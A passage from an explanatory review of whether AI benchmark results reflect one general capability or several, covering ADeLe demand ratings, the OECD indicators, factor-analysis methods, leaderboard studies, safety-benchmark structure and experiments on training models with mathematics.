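| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand marks rank questions better than the trained Llama on new tasks, but not on familiar ones. Using them also takes far fewer resources once the questions have been marked. Their predicted probabilities are more accurate too, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

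Predictive accuracy fell most for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of very hard questions, which would make it a growing problem as models improve. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC for the two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), not the share of predictions that were correct.

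The method also helps explain a long-running disagreement about whether language models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), researchers reached opposite answers because their tests required very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft notes that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. A single ability could produce such a gap, as with GPT-5 mini's scores on easy and hard mathematics.

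### Ten areas averaged, and nine kept apart

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) applied the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to AI more directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it in ten equally weighted areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

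The profile comes from the layered view, but the total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system with perfect marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth would score 90%, the same as one that reached 90% in all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves, comparing a system that scores 90% but can't store memories to a person with amnesia. Memory would then be a bottleneck skill, meaning that the whole task fails without it, however strong the other skills are.

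Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of combining abilities, though only for single questions. In a simple version of ADeLe's predictor, each gap between ability and demand gives a chance of success, 1 / (1 + exp(demand − ability)). For the model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, which hides the 12%. The geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, because it gives low values more influence. Across all 15 models, the ordinary average had an AUROC of 0.741 and the geometric mean 0.738, while a compromise between the two had the highest, 0.757. It therefore seems right to give low chances some extra weight, but the evidence from these short text questions is slight.

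The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine separate scales and doesn't average them. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in a trial version in June 2025, cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, vision, the handling of objects, the intelligence of robots, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning) and a combination of knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, which is roughly full human ability. Experts placed the best language models of the time at level 3 on the language scale and on the knowledge, learning and memory scale, and at level 2 to 3 on metacognition. GPT-4o was at level 2 for social interaction. These ratings describe GPT-4o's generation, and much stronger models have appeared since.

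Even on one of the nine scales, systems with different strengths and weaknesses can get the same rating. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but limited skill at solving social problems, while GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity.

### Lists chosen in advance

One objection to all three projects is that researchers chose the abilities before seeing any results. A list of 18 abilities will produce 18 scores whether or not systems differ in 18 ways. In ADeLe's own marks, the learning and abstraction scale has correlations above 0.8 with two other scales, so the questions rarely separate them. Similarity between lists does not confirm them either, because several of ADeLe's researchers helped write the OECD's scales and most such lists draw on the same human psychology.

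The ADeLe Team replies that factor analysis has a worse problem, which is that it detects an ability only if test-takers differ in it. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, will not appear as a factor. This matters little for humans, whose population is fairly stable, but the population of AI models changes every few months, and studies of different models have found different numbers of factors. The team makes the same complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks are used to fit it.

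The second reply is that the choice of list matters less if one checks how well each list predicts. Zhou and colleagues did this in their supplement. They had GPT-4o mark the same questions with Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six levels of learning that teachers use, and give each question a single overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks seem to be swapped, so the columns below follow the ADeLe figures quoted with them.

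| Description of each question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe figures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of them | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Comparing how well lists of skills predict performance can separate good lists from bad ones, since Bloom's taxonomy does worse than a plain difficulty rating. It gives less support for having 18 skills on the list. On new benchmarks, six figures predict almost as well as 19, and the difficulty rating alone achieves about four-fifths of ADeLe's gain over chance. But the same six may not be the right ones for other models. Logical reasoning is the second most useful figure for predicting the Llama models, but it is not among the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

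These tests also concern the questions (the columns of the score matrix) more than the models (the rows). Each predictor deals with one model at a time, so its success shows that several features of a question affect whether that model answers it correctly, but not that models differ from one another on several dimensions.

The ADeLe Team thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities and also call them "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. But people usually judge jaggedness by human standards. If all models were strong and weak at the same tasks, they would look jagged compared with a person but would still rank in a single order.

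## How many dimensions benchmark results contain

Researchers who have analysed similar score matrices disagree about whether the AI models in the rows rank in a single order. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one, while Krakauer found a first component that weakened when reasoning models arrived.

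| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | three factors, 82% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of variance | eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | parallel analysis | one factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 8, then 4 | 4 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | first component falls from 92% to 64% of variance |

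The counts differ partly because the researchers used different rules for when to stop, and partly because they gave different tests to different models.

### When to stop counting

A matrix with 44 tests can have up to 44 components, many of them mostly noise, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. Kaiser's rule, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1960, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test.

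The trouble with this rule is that luck alone can push an eigenvalue above 1. If all the scores were random, the true correlations would be 0 and the true eigenvalues would all be 1. In a finite sample, though, some tests correlate by chance, which raises some eigenvalues and lowers others. For p tests and n test-takers, the largest one is roughly

largest random eigenvalue ≈ (1 + √(p/n))²

With 44 tests and 60 models, as in the study by Maimon and colleagues, this gives about 3.4. More than a dozen of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and an analyst following Kaiser's rule would keep them all.

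Parallel analysis, proposed in 1965 by John Horn of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, corrects for this. The analyst generates many sets of random scores with the same number of tests and test-takers as the real data. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue is higher than the eigenvalue in the same position in a chosen share of the random sets, usually 95%.

The other two rules in the table are the Hull method and a variance threshold. The Hull method balances how well a set of factors fits the data against the number of factors. With a variance threshold, the analyst adds factors until together they explain a chosen share of the variance, so a more varied set of tests tends to produce a higher count.

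Maimon and colleagues describe eight factors as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, not as the one correct number. When they refitted the data with six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight stayed roughly the same and the additional factors were redundant. The eight also reappeared when the team left out a random 30% of the models, which suggests they are stable but doesn't show how many of them matter.

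Their method, a rotation called varimax, also hides any general factor. It keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours solutions in which each factor depends strongly on a few tests. For the two verbal and two numerical tests used earlier to illustrate Thurstone's factors, varimax would produce "verbal skill" and "number skill" but no general ability, even though the correlations had not changed. A list of eight uncorrelated skills therefore does not show whether a strong general factor runs through all 44 tasks. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.51.

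### Which models took which tests

The study by Burnell and colleagues is now dated, since its models are from 2020 to 2023, and 17 of the 29 came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, lower than in most later studies. The team interpreted the three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

Even three factors fitted these data poorly. RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below about 0.08, was 0.26. The exact number of factors is very uncertain because there were so few models, although a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples also gave three.

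The results for models trained to follow instructions are still relevant to the single-ability view. These models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it improved one skill at the expense of another. But these are only correlations, and just four of the 27 tasks define the language-modelling factor, so an analysis that left out those four would not detect the factor.

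Maimon and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including summaries, legal questions and toxic comments. Some of their eight factors rest on little evidence. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor they call social and ethical judgement, so that factor explains at most about 14% of any task's variance. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on another factor, truthful instruction following, so this one model out of 60 accounts for about 45% of the factor's variance (5.2² = 27, out of a total of 60).

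The team compared its skills with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings. A plain average of the task scores predicted popularity better, with a correlation of about 0.86. The correlations for individual skills ranged from 0.70 for general language understanding to −0.81 for a factor that combines fine-grained inference with tests of social bias. A profile of the eight skills can therefore show that two equally popular models have different strengths.

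Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in the results of 10 benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They then built their own tests, based on those psychologists use to examine specific mental functions, and gave them to 10 models. A combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

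One of the new tests produced very different results. In it, a model sees a grid of shapes with one missing and must choose the shape that completes the pattern. Scores on this puzzle correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual patterns. The 0.87 is uncertain because only six models had results on both tests. Still, it illustrates how a set of benchmarks can appear one-dimensional because it lacks a test that would separate the models.

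### Why the first component weakened

The choice of models matters just as much, as Krakauer's results show. The first share was 92% for the early group, 80% for a group of seven models from mid-2024, and 64% for the latest group, the only one that included reasoning models. When Krakauer instead added models in order of release and kept the old ones, the share stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%.

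The same scores produce both patterns because large gaps in release date hide models' specialities, as Epoch AI warned about its own correlations. Specialities account for more of the difference between models released within a few months of each other. These data will look nearly one-dimensional to a forecaster tracking progress over several years, but a buyer choosing among current models may see more dimensions.

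However, the evidence that a second dimension appeared with reasoning models is weak. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last four models, which would pass Kaiser's rule. That figure can't be on the usual scale, because four benchmarks have a total variance of 4 and the first component's 64% share leaves only 1.44 for all the others. Rescaled to match the reported shares, the second eigenvalue is about 1.41. Four models can produce at most three components with any variance, and the eigenvalues of those three add up to 4, for an average of 1.33. A second eigenvalue of 1.41 would therefore be unremarkable even for random scores. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

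Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. The ten correlations had a mean of −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but the subtraction produces nearly this result by arithmetic alone. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five variables that have similar spread and always sum to zero have a mean correlation of −0.25.

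The pairs that stayed clearly positive are better evidence. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. This suggests that some models are better at hard reasoning and others at carrying out routine steps, but the difference is small, since the second component explained only 7% of the variance.

### Single questions or whole benchmarks

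Most of these studies used one total score per benchmark. Analysing the same answers question by question can give a different number of dimensions, because adding up many questions cancels much of the luck and magnifies whatever the questions share.

Suppose two benchmarks have 100 questions each. Questions from the same benchmark correlate at 0.10, and questions from different benchmarks correlate at 0.08. Any two questions then have little in common, but the correlation between the two total scores is

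0.08 / ((1 + 99 × 0.10) / 100) = 0.73

| | 200 single questions | 2 total scores |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue | 18.9 | 1.73 |
| First component's share of variance | 9% | 87% |
| Second eigenvalue | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Components kept under Kaiser's rule | 2 | 1 |

An analyst who had only each benchmark's total score would report a single dominant dimension. With results for individual questions, the analyst would find that the first dimension explains a far smaller share of the variation and, with enough test-takers, that a second dimension separates the benchmarks. Totals also hide differences between parts of a benchmark, such as the physics and biology questions in a science test.

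Individual questions scored as right or wrong can correlate strongly only if similar numbers of models pass them. Suppose 10% of models pass a hard question, 90% pass an easy one, and every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one. One ability explains these results perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.11. Easy questions will therefore correlate mainly with other easy ones and hard questions with hard ones, and an ordinary factor analysis may show two abilities when the questions differ only in difficulty. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each question's difficulty separately.

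Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, combined the two approaches. They applied the two-parameter model to the individual questions in each of eight safety benchmarks, giving each language model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 language models with complete results. Because this design treats each benchmark as measuring one ability, they also fitted a statistical model with several abilities directly to the questions.

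### Safety benchmarks need more than one factor

The eight benchmarks test whether an AI model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, and the one-factor model had an RMSEA, a measure of poor fit, of 0.32. The team also used CFI, which compares the fit with that of a statistical model in which the benchmarks are unrelated. A perfect fit has a CFI of 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

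| Factors | Variance explained | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 69% | 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | 0.97 |

Parallel analysis also indicated three factors when the researchers matched it to their factor analysis method, but only two when they based it on principal components.

One factor fails mainly because the benchmarks don't all correlate positively with each other (they have no positive manifold). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give credit for refusing harmful requests, and their ability estimates correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor behind this pattern refusal strictness. A second factor, truthfulness, is almost uncorrelated with it (0.01).

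The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. It depends on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. They are the only two of the eight that score answers by simple text matching, so some of what they share may come from the scoring method rather than the models' behaviour. Even so, no single safety score can rank models correctly on every benchmark, because some benchmarks correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard. The same statistical methods that find one dominant factor in capability tests can find several when the test-takers differ in several ways.

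### One factor on a 2026 leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways to test whether benchmark results contain more than one dimension. The structural test uses the correlations between benchmarks to check whether some benchmarks form a separate factor. The predictive test checks whether several factors predict unseen scores better than a single number does.

Zhu's data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Haznitrama and colleagues used an earlier version of the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not independent. Zhu treats each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration. Of the 548 configurations on the leaderboard, 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks that Zhu selected.

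Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu calls them economic. GDPval compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work done through a command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent has to use tools to handle a simulated customer's request. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions.

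All the benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. From this mean, the eigenvalue formula gives a lower bound of 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69 for the first eigenvalue, or 80.8% of the total variance of 12. Zhu reports a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4%, which is slightly below this bound because Zhu calculated the components from ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. An eigenvalue of 9.53 means that the ordinary correlations average at most 0.775.

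Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first eigenvalue was far above the random-data threshold of 1.79, which is close to the 1.83 that the rough formula gives for 12 tests and 96 test-takers. The second was 0.91, below both its random-data threshold of 1.57 and Kaiser's threshold of 1. A different criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured four factors, so an analyst could report either one factor or four from the same 96 rows.

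### Removing the effect of release dates

Later models do better on almost everything, so Zhu tested how much of the first factor reflects release dates, using a method adapted from Kearns's adjustment for model size. Zhu fitted a straight line relating scores to release date for each benchmark, then repeated the factor analysis using only each score's distance from the line.

Zhu extracted three factors to measure the change, because a single factor would always account for 100% of the common variance (the variance that the benchmarks share). The first factor's share fell from 74.5% before the adjustment to 59.6% after it. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is just short of the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no drop or with one twice as large.

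The result also depends on how Zhu counts models. The original plan was to use one row per model, and with 89 models counted this way, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu still reports the test as failed because the main analysis used configurations.

These shares may also understate the general factor. In the three-factor solution before the adjustment, the squared loadings add up to 7.79 for the first factor and 2.34 for the second, but the second principal component had an eigenvalue of only 0.91. No direction uncorrelated with the first component can account for more variance than the second component, so the second factor must include some of the general variance. When Zhu used rank correlations instead, the first factor's share before the adjustment rose to 94.5%.

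Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment, so release dates don't account for all of the correlation between benchmarks. This agrees with Krakauer's earlier result. Removing the time trend from 19 models' scores lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but parallel analysis still kept only that component.

### The failed test for an economic factor

Zhu had also predicted that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the date adjustment. The prediction required parallel analysis to keep a factor on which all four had loadings of at least 0.40, higher than their loadings on any other factor. It failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks.

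In the three-factor solution, which parallel analysis did not support, the economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same factor, at 0.50 to 1.01. But two benchmarks outside the economic group also had high loadings on it: Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult coding tasks, at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, at 0.69. The three factors were also closely related, with two of the correlations between them at 0.67 and 0.72. Zhu treats this pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data.

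### Predicting a benchmark from the others

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. One version used only each configuration's mean score on those 11 benchmarks, and the other used three factors. Zhu fitted each version on four-fifths of the configurations, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had been in the test group once. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time so that no test score could influence them.

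With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, the single mean explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the mean reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain.

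The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether their scores are above or below certain values, then predict from each group's average. With random forests, using the three factors instead of the single mean increased the squared error by 0.23, roughly doubling it. With gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the increase was 0.18. The single mean did better on all four economic benchmarks with both methods.

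A likely reason is that trees handle this kind of data inefficiently. If overall ability is spread across three related factors, a linear formula can add them, while a tree has to approximate the sum with many splits, each of which leaves fewer of the 96 configurations for the next. Tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the single mean, so Zhu gives more weight to the linear results. But the original plan didn't specify which method would decide the test, so the success is less convincing than it would be if the method had been chosen in advance.

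### How both results can hold

The structural test found one factor, but the linear methods predicted better with several. These results are compatible because the two tests have very different thresholds. Parallel analysis required the second component to have an eigenvalue of 1.57, or 13% of the total variance, but it accounted for only 7.6%. A component that small can still contain useful information, and the predictive test only requires it to reduce the error reliably.

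The earlier example with two verbal and two numerical tests shows the same thing. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.58 and tests of different kinds at 0.42, so two dimensions are present by construction. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.58 + 2 × 0.42 = 2.42 and the second is 1 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.74, so Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both keep only one factor.

Suppose someone predicts scores on one verbal test from the other three tests. The plain mean of those three explains 34.5% of the variance. A linear formula with separate weights explains 38.7%, and it gives the other verbal test about three times the weight of each numerical test. The gain of about 4 percentage points, which is close to Zhu's, comes from a dimension that both rules discarded.

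A failed structural test is therefore poor evidence that a smaller dimension doesn't exist. The same caution applies to the second component that Epoch AI found in its data and nicknamed "Claudiness". The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index includes people, so it may reveal dimensions that comparing models alone can't.

But the predictive result doesn't establish a separate economic ability either, because the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the mean did. The average improvement was 0.048, slightly more than for the economic benchmarks, so what the mean misses isn't specific to paid work.

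Some of the gain might not require a second dimension. If one ability lay behind all 12 benchmarks but some measured it more precisely than others, a formula that gave those benchmarks more weight would outperform the plain mean. Three factors make such weighting possible, so it would be fairer to compare them with a single score that also has well-chosen weights. Zhu tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, so it was a poor measure of general ability.

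When Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three stayed among the predictors. Three factors may have done better only because they gave more weight to these similar benchmarks. Hiding all four at once would show how well academic and coding tests alone can predict scores on work-like tasks. Zhu describes this as the sharper test but did not run it.

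## Why scores on different tasks rise together

A strong first factor shows that scores rise together, but it doesn't show why. Greg Burnham described two possible causes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one through unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

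AI has seemed narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text from the web, yet they overtook systems built for particular language tasks.

In a deep world, a forecaster can take progress in mathematics as a sign of progress in work that nobody measures. In a contingent world, as Burnham points out, all abilities will keep improving only while developers can afford each improvement. AI might not improve at all on a task if no developer has paid for that improvement.

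Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still treats the question as open. It also suggests a more specific version of the deep explanation, in which scores rise largely because models can reason coherently over longer stretches of text.

### How a shared trend produces a correlation

Suppose coding and translation are unrelated skills, but developers improve both every year. Each score is then the sum of a trend, which depends only on the model's release date, and the model's own variation in that skill. Let the trend have a variance of 3 across all models and each skill's own variation a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4. The two scores share only the trend, so their covariance is 3:

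correlation = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Models released at the same time have the same trend value, so their scores differ only because of each model's own variations. These variations are unrelated across tasks, so the correlation between task scores among such models is 0.

With 12 independent skills of this kind, the first component would have an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.75 = 9.25, or 77% of the variance. In Zhu's analysis of 12 real benchmarks, the first component explained 79%. Unrelated skills can therefore produce a first component about as large as the one on a real leaderboard.

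Comparing models with similar release dates removes the trend over time, but other shared causes can remain. A developer with more money can buy better training data for every subject, so its models may do well at everything even if the skills are separate. In the table below, half of the variation among models released together comes from a shared cause like this.

| What the two scores share | Correlation across all models | Correlation among models released together |
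|---|---|---|
| A trend | 0.75 | 0 |
| A trend and the developer's budget | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| A trend and a general ability | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Zhu and Krakauer both found one factor after adjusting for release date, which is evidence against release date as the explanation for the correlations. But their results can't show whether budgets or general ability explains them, because both would produce the same correlations.

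### The component that separates Claude models

Burnham looked for signs of separate skills by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, he used its best score. He filled each gap in the score matrix with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

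The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was on the borderline of what parallel analysis would keep. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35 and 0.37). Its largest negative weights were for two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26).

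A colleague recognised this profile as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI, so the component was nicknamed "Claudiness". Burnham takes this pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

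He also warns that this evidence is not very strong, and his method adds other reasons for caution. Filling in missing scores from similar models can make one developer's models look more alike than they are. It also reuses the same scores, so random data without gaps filled in the same way would set too low a threshold for the second component. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that Burnham's benchmarks, like those in earlier factor studies, cover too few kinds of task. A small second component also rules out only an extreme deep world, in which developers can't specialise at all.

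Burnham thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is better evidence. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. But Burnham notes that developers might buy such data even if the resulting skills carried over well to other tasks.

### Removing the effect of model size

Model size is another possible shared cause. Kearns tested this using 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, with a floor for guessing. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores and correlated the differences across tasks.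 The mean rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the differences in that factor. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and transforms the scores to fit S-shaped curves, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But an analysis with the same transformation but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

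The lower correlation doesn't show that the general factor is an illusion either. Suppose one real ability accounts for 64% of the variance in every task, so that any two scores correlate at 0.64. Suppose also that size produces about half of the differences in that ability, or 0.31 of each score's total variance of 1. Removing the effect of size takes 0.31 away from both the shared variance and the total:

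(0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48

A single real ability that depends partly on size would thus produce the drop that Kearns found. The assumed 0.31 is within the 12% to 52% range for the separate tasks, and "about half" is close to the 47% for the general factor. Kearns makes no causal claim from these data.

Similarly, removing the effect of age would lower the correlation between children's reading and arithmetic scores, but ten-year-olds really do read better than six-year-olds. If larger models are more capable, adjusting for size removes some of that difference in ability along with any misleading trend. Zhu's adjustment for release date also removes any growth in general ability over time. The growth that comes with scale is a large part of what forecasters need to predict.

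The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also hard to interpret, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. Many of these models are probably close variants of one another, like those that Ilić and Gignac removed, and the strengths that such variants share would raise the correlation.

### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can test the causes more directly by training a model on one subject and measuring how its scores on others change. In a deep world, training that makes a model better at mathematics should also improve its coding, planning and reading. In a contingent world, only mathematics should improve, and other scores should stay level or fall as the model loses some of what it had learnt.

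The result depends partly on how researchers train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a checker marks correct.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using only mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the team kept those with correct answers.

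| Average score | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 46 | 21 | 53 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all 12 tests, as the deep explanation predicts. But about two-thirds of its gain on the four other reasoning tests came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored only 10.7%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model on that test. If the starting score were 54.3%, the average gain on the four tests would be about 10 points instead of 21.

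Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They tested both models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of which were not about mathematics. The table gives changes in percentage points for 11 of the 18.

| Benchmark | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Gemma, reinforcement learning | Qwen, supervised fine-tuning |
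|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +18.8 | +2.5 | +48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| CodeContests (coding) | +2.6 | −3.4 | −9.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 | −10.2 |
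| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | −7.7 | −1.2 | −49.5 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 other benchmarks and Gemma on only four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Qwen gained an average of 12.1 points in mathematics and 3.4 points elsewhere, but the average gain elsewhere drops to 0.5 points without the very large gain on CoQA. Gemma is a weaker test of whether gains in mathematics spread to other tasks, because its average mathematics score rose by only 2.2 points.

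These mixed results don't fit an extreme version of either explanation. They also conflict with the earlier experiment. Huan and colleagues found that Qwen got slightly better at following instructions and spotting invented facts, while Cheng and colleagues found that it got worse. Both teams started from the same model and used mathematics problems from the same collection, so details of training and testing can evidently change whether these skills improve or decline.

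### Changes in skill and changes in habit

Some of these changes may have little to do with ability. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which requires a "Yes" or "No" answer. Guessing would score much higher, so the model must have stopped answering in the required form. In one ToolUse example, the model trained by reinforcement learning made the correct tool call, then invented further steps and repeated calls, and the grader marked its answer wrong.

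Cheng and colleagues attribute transfer between subjects to a model's choice of strategy. They compared Qwen before and after reinforcement learning on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question, and had another language model classify the solution methods. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the model used three methods before training, but afterward all 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where the answer could lie. The trained model will do better on tasks that suit the methods it now uses more, and worse on tasks that need those it uses less.

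This account resembles Thomson's theory of overlapping bonds, because tasks improve together if the same strategies work for them. It does not require a single ability, but it does allow work on one subject to help another, which would be impossible in a strictly contingent world.

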